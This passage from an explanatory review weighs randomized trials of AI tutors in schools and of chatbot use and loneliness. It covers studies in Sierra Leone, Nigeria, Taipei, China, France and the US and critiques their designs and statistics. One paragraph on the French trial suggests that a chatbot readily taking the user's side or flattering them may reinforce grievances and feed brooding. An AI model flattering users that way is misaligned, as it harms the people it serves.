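Google and Fab AI suspect that poor reading, low motivation and unfamiliarity with computers held the weaker students back. In focus groups after the trial, 11 teachers said that students struggled to read or write well enough for the lessons, and three said Gemini's replies were too long. The test results do not support the reading explanation. Students' scores on a reading test at the start made no clear difference to how much they gained from Gemini. Even the weakest readers seem to have gained about as much as the others, although that estimate is imprecise.

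Another possibility is that the stronger student in each pair did most of the thinking. Nine teachers described pairing strong students with weak ones. Google can't check this in the chat logs because students shared devices and the researchers could not link conversations to individual test scores.

Stronger students may also appear to have gained more partly because Gemini helped in grade 8 and not in grade 7. The Gemini classes scored about 0.35 SD higher than the control classes in grade 8, but 0.08 SD lower in grade 7. Both grades took the same test, and the older students presumably started with higher scores. Google and Fab AI analyzed starting scores and grade separately, so we can't tell whether grade explains part of the pattern. The loss in grade 7 is statistically significant, but with only 16 classes in that grade it could still easily be due to chance. The grade results appear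 in the report's appendix, and Ghahramani doesn't mention them.

The chat logs suggest that students used Gemini sensibly. Another Google model classified the conversations. Those in which students mainly wanted answers made up 5 percent of all messages, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2 percent of its replies. In Turkey, by contrast, students with the plain chatbot mostly asked for answers. But in Sierra Leone the teachers wrote the opening messages and walked around the room to keep students on task, so we don't know how the same students would use Gemini at home.

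### Nigeria, Taipei and rural China

The World Bank's trial in Nigeria found an effect of similar size, but its control group was quite different. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, studied an after-school English program in nine schools in Benin City. For six weeks in 2024, students could attend two 90-minute sessions a week, working in pairs with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, then powered by GPT-4, under a teacher's guidance. The researchers assigned places by lottery among individual students who had signed up, and those who lost got no extra sessions.

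On a paper test at the end, lottery winners scored 0.24 SD higher in English than the control group. The more widely reported figure of 0.31 SD also includes questions about AI and digital skills, topics the control group had less reason to know. The winners also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's English exam, which covered the whole year and which the researchers didn't write.

However, up to 18 hours of extra English with a teacher in the room would probably help students even without a chatbot, so De Simone and colleagues cannot separate the effect of Copilot from that of the extra time. The Sierra Leone trial is better evidence about a chatbot's own effect, because Gemini replaced ordinary lessons.

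Attrition was also severe, with only 422 of the 657 lottery winners and 337 of the 671 losers taking the final test. De Simone and colleagues calculated how far the missing students could have distorted the result, under certain assumptions, and still found a benefit. Excluding one large school reduces the overall effect from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. The program probably helped, but the researchers' projection of 1.2 to 2.2 SD for a full school year assumes that students would keep gaining at the same rate for 36 weeks, which a six-week trial can't test.

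As in Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more, and so did students from better-off families. De Simone and colleagues mention that this was one of the first experiences with a computer for many of the poorer students. That fits Google's suspicion about computer skills.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Taipei in which high-school students learned Python for five months on a tutoring platform that used GPT-4o. Every student had the same chatbot, which held back answers until the student had made a serious effort. Only the order of the practice problems differed. Half of the students worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose problems for the other half. The algorithm's group scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam, and weaker students gained most. Because both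 groups had the chatbot, the trial did not measure the effect of having an AI tutor.

The algorithm used each student's code and chatbot conversations to estimate what they had understood, then picked a suitable level of difficulty. Students took the final exam on paper, without devices. Beginners gained 0.22 SD from the algorithm, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Problems at the right level might also help beginners in Sierra Leone, but a Python course in Taipei is very different from a mathematics class in Port Loko.

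*Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in rural China, with 8,647 students from 315 primary-school classes. One group practiced with AI software that tailored exercises to each student, another used ordinary practice software, and a third did activities without either. The AI software did not significantly raise achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out more than a trivial gain. For students in the middle third, it may have been less effective than the ordinary software.

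Ma and colleagues describe personalized practice software, not a chatbot, so their result doesn't contradict the one from Sierra Leone. But it's unclear why personalization helped in Taipei and not in rural China. Chung and colleagues argue that older systems have too little information about the student, little more than whether an answer was right. Their own algorithm could also use what students wrote. That difference may explain the results, but nobody has compared the two systems on the same students. The Taipei students were also older and were working toward a certificate they could use in college applications.

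| Trial | What the AI group had | What the comparison group had | Effect on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Gemini in half of the mathematics lessons | Ordinary mathematics lessons | 0.26 SD |
| Nigeria | Extra English sessions with Copilot | No extra sessions | 0.24 SD in English |
| Taipei | AI tutor, with problems chosen by an algorithm | The same AI tutor, with a fixed order of problems | 0.15 SD |
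| Rural China | Personalized AI practice software | Ordinary practice software, or activities without it | No significant gain |

Of these trials, only the one in rural China included a group that used ordinary educational software. In Sierra Leone, the Gemini classes got tablets or computers, a new kind of lesson and an on-site monitor who fixed technical problems. Teachers said students rushed to these classes. Some of the 0.26 SD effect may come from that excitement, and a third group with tablets and ordinary exercises would have shown how much.

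*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students used Khan Academy in their daily remedial mathematics sessions and gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, which suggests that the program could be good value. They seldom used the tutor, and their gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Khan Academy had no part in the study. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, its founder, Khan, focused on a larger figure, 0.14 SD, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation.

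### OpenAI's trials with university students

OpenAI describes its trial of study mode in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, in sessions of about 40 minutes. Two groups used slightly different versions of study mode. The control group used Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with AI summaries switched off.

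In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15 percent higher than the control group. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but OpenAI could not distinguish the difference from chance. OpenAI says technical problems reduced study time for some students with study mode. Both results are intention-to-treat effects.

A clear gain on one of two exams is encouraging but weak evidence, since two independent exams give almost a 10 percent chance of at least one false positive. OpenAI was still analyzing the data when it published these results in March 2026. The 15 percent gain is relative to the control group's score, so it would turn a 60 into a 69. Readers can't compare it with the effects in the table without knowing the spread of scores.

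The trial also had no group that used ordinary ChatGPT, so OpenAI's results don't show whether study mode or a plain chat is better for a student preparing for an exam.

OpenAI ran its other trial with Bocconi University in Milan and reported it in *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026). More than 1,000 first-year students wrote marketing recommendations for the university's merchandise store. The researchers randomly assigned each class period to get access to GPT-4o, a short exercise in reasoning about cause and effect, both, or neither.

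Students with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher on a five-point scale and made recommendations closer to those of three experts. The reasoning exercise didn't raise scores, but students who did it had ideas that differed more from their classmates'. Students given both got both benefits. The four-group design is a strength because it shows that ChatGPT and the exercise had different effects.

But the students with ChatGPT could use it while writing the work that graders marked. The scores therefore measure what people can produce with ChatGPT, as they did for Noy and Zhang's press releases, and OpenAI describes no later test without it. OpenAI itself points out that a polished answer now reveals less about what a student understands.

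### The Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

OpenAI concluded from its study-mode trial that a single exam is too narrow a measure. An exam score doesn't show whether students become less persistent or less motivated over several months. OpenAI has developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and SCALE, a Stanford research group. The suite has five parts, and schools can add their own records.

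| Part | What it does | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how ChatGPT teaches | None, since this part is a treatment and measures nothing |
| Learning interaction classifiers | Find moments of learning in conversations and label them, for example for engagement or error correction | Chat logs |
| Learning quality graders | Score whether the student reached the goal and whether ChatGPT taught well | Chat logs |
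| Longitudinal learning graders | Follow changes in a student's engagement, persistence and study strategies | Chat logs |
| Standardized measures | Test abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access | Established tests by outside developers, taken in ChatGPT |
| Schools' records, where available | Add exam scores, attendance or classroom observations | Schools |

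The three parts that use chat logs can help explain why a version of ChatGPT works, and can do so quickly for a huge number of students. Because students who don't use ChatGPT have no chat logs, researchers running a randomized trial can use these scores to compare two versions of ChatGPT, but not to compare ChatGPT with a textbook.

The scores can also mislead. A student who gets a hint, closes the laptop and spends half an hour solving the problem on paper could look the same in the log as one who gave up. OpenAI also wants to track what it calls productive engagement, which includes how often students have educational conversations with ChatGPT. This partly measures usage, so it would also rise if students became dependent on ChatGPT.

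The Taipei trial shows how to test whether signals from chat logs are useful. Chung and colleagues also had an AI model judge the quality of students' conversations, used those judgments in their algorithm, and then gave every student a paper exam independent of the logs. If students whose conversations score well in OpenAI's suite also do better on exams taken without ChatGPT, teachers will have a good reason to trust the scores.

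The standardized tests and school records could provide such a check. Outside developers wrote the tests, but students take them inside ChatGPT, so researchers would have to make sure that nobody gets help from it. Exams that schools write and supervise would be more independent, but OpenAI plans to include them only where available.

As of March 2026, OpenAI and its partners were testing the suite in Estonia with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18, in a study lasting several months. OpenAI said the validation included a randomized trial but did not explain which groups would be compared. It plans to publish more research and release the suite for schools and universities.

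### A maker's own yardstick

Involving companies in these trials has benefits. Google could set every student's account to Guided Learning and analyze all 113,344 messages. Google and Fab AI published their results about five months after the last lesson, which is fast for education research. A university would struggle to organize a study of 20,000 ChatGPT users without OpenAI's help. A company that finds a weakness in its tutor can also fix it.

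The objection is that a company that decides how to measure its own product can choose a measure that makes the product look better than it is, even if everyone involved is honest. OpenAI's instructions for study mode tell ChatGPT to guide students step by step and check their understanding. Its graders give high scores to conversations that follow sound teaching principles, so ChatGPT could score very well while students learn little. OpenAI also plans to use the suite to improve its models. As it trains ChatGPT to get higher scores from the graders, those scores will become a less reliable measure of learning.

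The Sierra Leone trial avoids much of this problem. The researchers registered it in advance, had an outside firm write the test and published the poor result for grade 7, but their data are not public. De Simone and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) lets other researchers check the analysis of the Nigerian trial.

Google says it is running more trials of Guided Learning in other countries. The public registry lists one in India, for grades 8 and 9, under almost the same title (2025) as the one in Sierra Leone. Because the trial is registered, people will be able to tell if its results are never published.

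## Loneliness after weeks of daily chatbot conversation

To find out whether a chatbot makes people more or less lonely, researchers have to ask them. Most use a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1970s. In the full version, people read 20 statements, such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and mark how often they feel that way. Shorter versions have three or eight questions.

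Loneliness scores tend to change slowly because people report how often they feel lonely, not how lonely they feel right now. Researchers also score the answers differently. If each answer is scored from 1 to 4, a drop in someone's total from 45 to 41 is a 9 percent improvement. If the same answers are scored from 0 to 3, the total drops from 25 to 21, a 16 percent improvement. Readers therefore can't compare percentages from trials that use different scoring.

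### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least a few minutes a day. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, about 11 per person per day.

Each person used a chatbot that communicated by text, in a neutral voice, or in a more expressive voice meant to be engaging. Some could talk about whatever they liked, while others received daily prompts about either impersonal subjects, such as history and technology, or their own lives, such as what they were grateful for. Combining the three versions with the three kinds of conversation produced nine groups of about 109 people each.

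The researchers measured four outcomes.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | What people report |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Eight-question UCLA scale | How often they feel left out, isolated or short of company |
| Social interaction with real people | Lubben Social Network Scale | How many relatives and friends they hear from, confide in and could ask for help |
| Emotional dependence on AI | Affective Dependence Scale, adapted from dependence on another person | How much they need the chatbot emotionally |
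| Problematic use of AI | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Signs of addiction, such as trying to cut down and failing |

This layout, called a factorial design, lets researchers answer two questions with the same participants. They can compare text with the neutral voice using everyone who had either one, about 327 people in each group, because random assignment spread the three kinds of conversation evenly between the groups. The margin of error for that comparison is about 0.15 SD, and smaller after adjustment for starting scores. For a comparison between two single combinations of text or voice and conversation type, with 109 people each, the margin is about 0.27 SD.

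The lack of any significant effect is therefore fairly good evidence that adding a voice or steering people toward personal topics does not change loneliness much within a month. This is weaker evidence about particular combinations, such as an engaging voice combined with personal topics.

Every participant in the trial used ChatGPT, so if it had made all 981 people slightly lonelier, or slightly less lonely, the nine groups would still have looked alike. The trial can help OpenAI choose between voices, but it can't show whether talking to ChatGPT every day makes people more or less lonely.

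Fang and colleagues found consistently worse outcomes among people who chose to use ChatGPT more, whichever group they were in. The trial randomized only the version of ChatGPT and the kind of conversation, and participants decided for themselves how long to chat. This finding therefore compares heavy and light users, as a survey would, and loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The same limitation applies to the finding that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, were more dependent on it.

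Another reason two of the outcomes are linked to heavy use is that their questionnaires ask about behavior that tends to accompany it. Someone who keeps trying and failing to cut down on ChatGPT will score high on problematic use and also send a lot of messages. To learn whether extra time causes harm, researchers would have to assign some people five minutes a day and others an hour.

### How the conclusions changed

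The results were more complicated in the first version of the paper, from March 2025. In that version, voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. OpenAI included much of this in its public summary of the research, which associated voice with better well-being when people used it briefly and with worse outcomes after prolonged daily use.

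In the revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions and lead with the link to voluntary use. They have dropped the conclusion that voice is good in small doses, though some people still cite the trial for it.

The earlier claim about voice was also weak because it compared voice with text among people who used ChatGPT a similar amount, and their amount of use was not settled until after they were randomly assigned to a group. Suppose neither version affects loneliness, but half of each group has some trouble during the month, such as a breakup. Those people end the month at 6 on a ten-point loneliness scale, and the rest end it at 3. If people with and without trouble are equally likely to become heavy users of text, but only those with trouble become heavy users of voice, heavy voice users will average 6 and heavy text users 4.5, even though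 voice had no effect.

| Average loneliness at the end | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Heavy users | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Voice appears to reduce loneliness with light use and increase it with heavy use, although it had no effect. The bottom row correctly shows this lack of effect because it compares participants by the group they were assigned to. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial wouldn't remove the false pattern, because the trouble arose later.

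This can't explain the earlier findings about personal conversations, since the researchers did assign those, but chance may. Comparing three versions and three kinds of conversation two at a time, on four outcomes, gives 24 comparisons, which would produce about one false positive on average. The first version's effects were small, and such effects can disappear when researchers change the statistical model.

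### A chatbot, a stranger and a diary

The trial described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* was less than a third as large but had better comparison groups. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester of university, when many people are lonely. For two weeks, one group texted every day with a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know. Another group chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All three used Discord, a messaging app.

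Students in the texting groups had to send only one message a day but sent about eight to ten, whether to a person or to Sam. Everyone filled in the UCLA scale before the trial and again on day 15.

Only the students who texted another student became significantly less lonely. According to the news site 404 Media, their loneliness fell by about 9 percent, compared with about 2 percent in both the chatbot group and the journal group.

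Sam's measured effect depends on the comparison. Sam seems to have helped a little compared with how students felt two weeks earlier, but it had no effect compared with the journal and did about 7 percentage points worse than another student. The comparison with the journal is the better measure of the chatbot's own effect, because students in both groups had a small daily task and a reason to put their thoughts into words. The comparison with a peer is more useful to a university deciding what to offer its new students.

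The peer group's results also show that loneliness can be reduced within two weeks and that the UCLA scale can detect the change. Fang and colleagues had no such group, so their results don't rule out that their questionnaires weren't sensitive enough to detect a change.

With about 99 students in each group, the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 0.28 SD before any adjustment, so Sam could have been modestly better or worse than the journal. UBC Psychology and 404 Media also describe the change within each group, and a significant change in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. Some of the benefit of texting a classmate may come from gaining an acquaintance on campus, which would make it harder to reproduce by pairing strangers who live far apart.

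Li thinks the chatbot, Sam, fell short because students could not give anything back. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. Li's explanation fits the messages, but it remains a guess because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to give or withhold support.

After the trial, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by those with the chatbot, Sam, and then those with the journal. Sam had done no more for students' loneliness than the journal, so return visits would have misled a developer about whether the chatbot was working.

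Dunn points out that university students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person. A little evidence supports this. Osmonbekov's *Fortune* article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. But the article mentions no comparison group, and the UBC students who only kept a journal became slightly less lonely.

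### Word games as the alternative

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika, a popular companion app, with word games, an activity that was neither social nor reflective. All 183 participants completed the 20-question UCLA loneliness scale four times over 21 days, and each earned about $110.

Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. The margin of error for a group comparison of this size is about 0.29 SD before adjustment, so the result is good evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence against a small one.

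Guingrich and Graziano emphasize that people with a stronger wish to connect with others tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. They suggest this may be cause for concern.

The measure behind that result counts good and bad impacts alike. Participants rated whether their daily task had harmed or helped their relationships on a seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral. The researchers scored each answer by its distance from 4, so a helpful 6 and a harmful 2 both scored 2. They also computed a separate score that keeps the direction, but the main finding uses the distance, so the "greater impact" it reports could be mostly helpful. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike, so this is another comparison between people who may differ in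 many ways.

### Personal conversations in France

The largest trial of this kind had the worst results for chatbots. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov, 12,365 people took part.

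The group assigned to talk to AI ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also reported feeling more depressed and ate dinner alone more often, though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

Fréget and colleagues set out their analysis in advance in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). They committed to estimating intention-to-treat effects and to correcting for testing several outcomes at once, which makes a chance finding less likely. They left open whether chatbot use would help or harm people. Talking about worries might help people work through them or lead them to brood, and using a chatbot might give people the confidence to see friends or take the place of seeing them. They also foresaw that people might come to value AI more without feeling any better, and planned to ask participants how much money they would need to be paid to give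 it up for a week.

The results fit the idea that chatbot conversations can encourage brooding and replace contact with other people. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI may sometimes reinforce a grievance and leave someone "slightly less inclined" to go out or call a friend. This could depend on how readily the chatbot takes the user's side, which other researchers have tested by varying how warm or flattering it is.

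Daily introspection is another possible explanation, because the control group did not have to do anything, while the others had to spend part of every day talking about their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns. Four weeks of that might make some people gloomier even if they wrote in a notebook instead. Being told to confide in a machine might also make people notice that they have nobody else to confide in. Fréget and colleagues could have separated the effect of the AI from that of introspection by adding a third group that wrote in a diary. Introspection is a less likely explanation for the extra dinners eaten alone, although participants reported those themselves too.

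A control group that carries on as usual shows what people would have done without the intervention. According to the registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the control group in this trial could keep using whatever AI they already used, so the trial measured the effect of more personal conversations, not of AI as such.

The harm may also be very small. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to complete the trial, enough for 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. They used the three-question UCLA scale, scored from 3 to 9. If its standard deviation is around 1.8 points, 0.06 SD is about a tenth of a point. The average score would rise by that much if one person in ten moved one answer up a step, for example from feeling left out "some of the time" to "often". Such a change hardly matters for one user but could matter across many millions.

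The French trial doesn't contradict the smaller ones, because a trial with a hundred people in each group would miss a 0.1 SD increase in loneliness that one with thousands would detect. Guingrich and Graziano's null result and the UBC comparison with a journal are both compatible with a harm or a benefit of that size. Studies with other designs give the French result some support. Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT users who stopped using AI became less lonely, and in Folk and Dunn's 12-month survey, people whose social use of chatbots had increased tended to feel more isolated later.

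### Relief after a chat

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) based the conclusion in their title on how lonely people said they felt around the time of a conversation. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas became interested when a start-up's investors told him that its app made users less lonely. He then built a friendly chatbot and found that 15 minutes with it made him feel better.

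*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports an experiment in which talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking with another person and better than other activities, such as watching YouTube videos. Participants had expected less relief than they got, which makes it less likely that expectation alone explains the result. In another experiment, people used a companion for a week and felt less lonely after each use. The published version of the paper attributes much of the effect to feeling heard.

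In the week-long experiment, people who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness, but Fang and colleagues found that heavier users did worse. Neither team assigned people to send more or fewer messages, so neither result shows whether sending more messages affects loneliness.

| Trial | What the researchers compared the chatbot with | When they measured loneliness | Loneliness with the chatbot |
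|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Other ways of using ChatGPT | After four weeks | No significant difference |
| UBC Psychology | A one-sentence journal | After two weeks | About the same |
| UBC Psychology | Texting another student | After two weeks | Fell less |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Over three weeks | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Carrying on as usual | After four weeks | Higher |
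| De Freitas and colleagues | Videos and other activities | Around a session | Lower |

The bottom row looks like an outlier, but it differs from the others in timing as well as in its result. Suppose a man's loneliness is normally 5 on a ten-point scale. At the start of a 16-hour day he has a chat that lowers it to 4, and the relief then halves every hour. After t hours, his loneliness is

5 − (1/2)^t.

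Three hours after the chat he is back to about 4.9. Averaged over the whole day, the relief is

(1/16) × ∫ (1/2)^t dt, from t = 0 to 16, ≈ 1/(16 ln 2) ≈ 0.09 points.

Suppose a user feels a full point less lonely after each daily chat. A researcher who asks him before and after each chat will record that drop every day of the trial, but asking him after a month how often he feels lonely will probably show no change, because a difference of 0.09 points is too small to notice.

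Now suppose the chats lead him to skip an occasional dinner with a friend, and this raises his normal loneliness level from 5 to 5.2. Each chat still brings a full point of relief, but his daily average is now about 5.1, slightly worse than before he had the chatbot. The same habits would produce De Freitas's result if he were measured in the morning and Fréget's if he were measured at the end of the month. He might also recommend the chatbot to others, since he feels the relief every day and can't know how the month would have gone without it.

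The UBC trial provides some evidence for this because it measured both time scales in the same people. Students who chatted with Sam were in a less negative mood afterward than those who wrote in the journal, but by day 15 their loneliness had fallen no more than the journal writers' had. Mood is not the same as loneliness, so the comparison with De Freitas's experiments is inexact.

The speed at which relief fades is invented here, and the result depends heavily on it. If the relief halved every eight hours instead of every hour, the man's average benefit would be more than half a point, enough to outweigh the lost dinners and perhaps to show up on a monthly questionnaire. Researchers could measure the speed by sending people a one-question survey at random times of day and comparing their answers with the time since their last chat. They would also have to randomize the chat times so that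 loneliness didn't influence when people chatted.

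## Two weeks without AI assistants

Trials that assign people to start talking to a chatbot mostly test it as a companion, but people rarely use ChatGPT for that. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million conversations in which only 1.9 percent of messages to ChatGPT were about relationships or personal reflection. Practical guidance, information and writing made up more than three-quarters of use.

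Using AI assistants for practical tasks could reduce people's social contact, since someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe might otherwise have phoned a parent. It could also save them time that they then spend with friends. To find out which effect is stronger, Zhao's team at Stanford ran a deactivation experiment, paying regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants altogether.

### Forty dollars a week

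The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users in the United States through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. To qualify, people had to have used ChatGPT for at least a month, for at least 15 minutes a day, and as their main assistant. They also had to use Chrome as their main browser and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 1,250 who qualified, 625 took part, between May and July 2026. Of these participants, 84 percent used AI most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially.

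The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without for one day. People who kept to their assignment earned $80 for the 14 days or $5.71 for the one day, which is the same daily rate. Everyone could earn another $22.25 for filling in surveys. OpenAI funded these payments through a research grant but had no role in the study's design or analysis.

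Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI services. It could not block apps on their phones, but it checked their ChatGPT accounts, which list conversations from every device. Participants rated their loneliness before the break, four times during it and once two weeks after it ended. On 11 other days they reported their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socializing and working.

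### Why the control group also stopped for a day

The design comes from studies of social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The people who deactivated it spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and they reported greater well-being. They also knew less about the news and still used Facebook less after the trial.

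In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale before the 2020 election, this time with Meta, which owns both platforms. They paid the treatment group to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the control group to do so for one week.

People who sign up to be paid for quitting, and then hear that they won't be quitting, know they are only there for comparison. Some will lose interest and leave, and others may answer the surveys differently because they have guessed what the researchers expect. If everyone gives up the product for at least a short time, the groups differ only in the length of the break and the size of the payment. A control group that carried on as usual would have been simpler, but Zhao's team lost little by avoiding one, since they measured the effect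 of 13 extra days without AI instead of 14.

| | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | AI assistants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 and 15,585 | 625 |
| Treatment group's break | Six weeks | Two weeks |
| Control group's break | One week | One day |
| Payment | $25 a week | $40 a week |
| Enforcement | Meta deactivated the accounts and measured use | Browser extension, checks of ChatGPT accounts, and participants' own reports |
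| Gap in completion of the final survey | About 2 percentage points | 11.7 percentage points |

### Less lonely, but no happier

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | 0.10 SD lower (p = 0.03) |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | 0.16 SD lower (p = 0.02) |
| Social support | 0.10 SD higher |
| In-person interaction | 0.18 SD higher |
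| Number of people they interacted with each day | 0.15 SD higher |
| Time spent socializing each day | 0.13 SD higher, not significant |
| Mood and general well-being | No significant difference |
| Working time | No significant difference |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the break had no effect. Based on these figures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop in loneliness is about 0.01 to 0.19 SD during the break and 0.03 to 0.30 SD after people had their assistants back. These ranges overlap so much that there is no good evidence the benefit grew.

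Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that the break significantly increased the time people spent socializing, but only the trend was significant. The gap between the groups widened by 0.024 SD a day, or about 0.3 SD from the first day to the last, but the average gap over the whole period could have been due to chance. The gap may have widened because people need time to rearrange their habits.

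The estimated effect on working time is close to zero, with an interval from about 0.2 SD less to 0.1 SD more, but it is hard to interpret. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that the trial did not establish whether people did as much work, or work of the same quality, in those hours. Someone who worked the usual eight hours but finished half as much would count as unchanged.

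### Asking a colleague instead

The researchers think that AI assistants displace small exchanges with other people. Asking a colleague a practical question, such as what to buy or how to word an email, can turn into a conversation. An assistant is always available and asking it doesn't interrupt anyone, so people stop asking each other.

Other research makes this plausible. In the trial that UBC Psychology describes, two weeks of texting with a stranger made students less lonely, although they gave each other company and not practical help. If everyday requests for help reduce loneliness even a little, losing them could matter.

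There is little direct evidence. At the end of the break, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed and used an AI model to sort the answers by theme. About 42 percent of respondents described an improvement, 42 percent described little or no change, and 9 percent said things were worse or mixed. Nineteen percent said they had sought out more interaction. Only 7.7 percent mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI, such as getting recipes from relatives or brainstorming with coworkers. If everyone who completed the survey answered this question, that is about 20 people. Slightly more mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions.

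People who weren't asked specifically about help may not have thought to mention it, so more than 7.7 percent probably did this. But only a few anecdotes support the main idea.

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the drop in loneliness might be due to changes in socializing. They multiplied the effect of the break on socializing after one week by the association between that socializing and loneliness at the end. The result was 0.025 SD for time spent socializing and 0.054 SD for satisfaction with social interactions. These estimates can't be added together, because people who see more of their friends also tend to be more satisfied with their social interactions.

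Random assignment supports only the first step. In the second, people who socialized more after a week may have already been becoming less lonely for some other reason. The analysis, which Zhao and colleagues call exploratory, also doesn't test whether people asked each other for help, since neither measure counts such requests. If people went out more because their evenings felt empty without ChatGPT, the numbers would be the same.

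The benefit of giving up ChatGPT was unrelated to how much time people had spent with AI each day, though we might expect the heaviest users to gain most if ChatGPT had been a substitute for other people. The benefit was larger among people with older accounts, and the researchers suggest that this is because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. That may be so, but people who signed up for ChatGPT early probably differ from later users in many other ways.

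### A tenth of a standard deviation

The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. They could detect one a third as large because they measured each person's loneliness several times. A single comparison between the groups would include all the variation between people who are always lonely and people who never are. Comparing each person's average during the break with their own starting score removes most of that variation. If any two of a person's scores have a correlation of r, and there are k surveys during the break, the variance of the change is

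σ²(1 − r)(1 + 1/k),

where σ² is the variance of a single score. With four surveys and a correlation of 0.75, this comes to 0.31σ². Each participant is then worth about three participants in a trial that surveys everyone only once, and the standard error falls from 0.080 to 0.045 SD. The published p-value implies almost exactly that standard error.

The formula assumes that a person's four later scores vary independently around a steady level, and the researchers' main statistical model makes a similar assumption. But someone whose relationship ends on the third day will probably score high on every later survey. Their four answers then contain less information than four independent ones would, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published figure.

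The researchers had also preregistered a different analysis, which compares only the last survey with the first. They report that it gave estimates of similar size and direction, but those estimates may not have been statistically significant. They used this simpler kind of comparison for the follow-up survey, where the margin of error was about 0.13 SD with 442 people. With the 500 people who finished the break, the margin would be only slightly smaller, so a drop of 0.10 SD would probably not have been significant.

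Even with a standard error of 0.045 SD, only estimates above about 0.09 SD reach significance. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the trial would have a one in five chance of detecting it, and the significant estimates would average about 0.11 SD. A published result of 0.10 SD is therefore quite compatible with a true effect half that size.

The Facebook studies also suggest that the effect may turn out smaller. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The precision-weighted average improvement in well-being was 0.11 SD, and the largest, 0.47 SD, came from a trial with 140 people. In Allcott and colleagues' own, far larger experiments, emotional state improved by 0.060 SD when people quit Facebook and 0.041 SD when they quit Instagram. Those two figures cover happiness, depression and anxiety, not loneliness, so they don't directly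 predict the effect of giving up AI assistants. But the trial of AI assistants would probably have missed an improvement in mood as small as the one from quitting Facebook.

### People who left the control group

By the end of the break, 85.9 percent of the two-week group were still answering surveys, compared with 74.3 percent of the one-day group. The one-day break was meant to keep these rates similar. Perhaps the one-day group's $5.71 was too little to keep people interested when the two-week group was earning $80.

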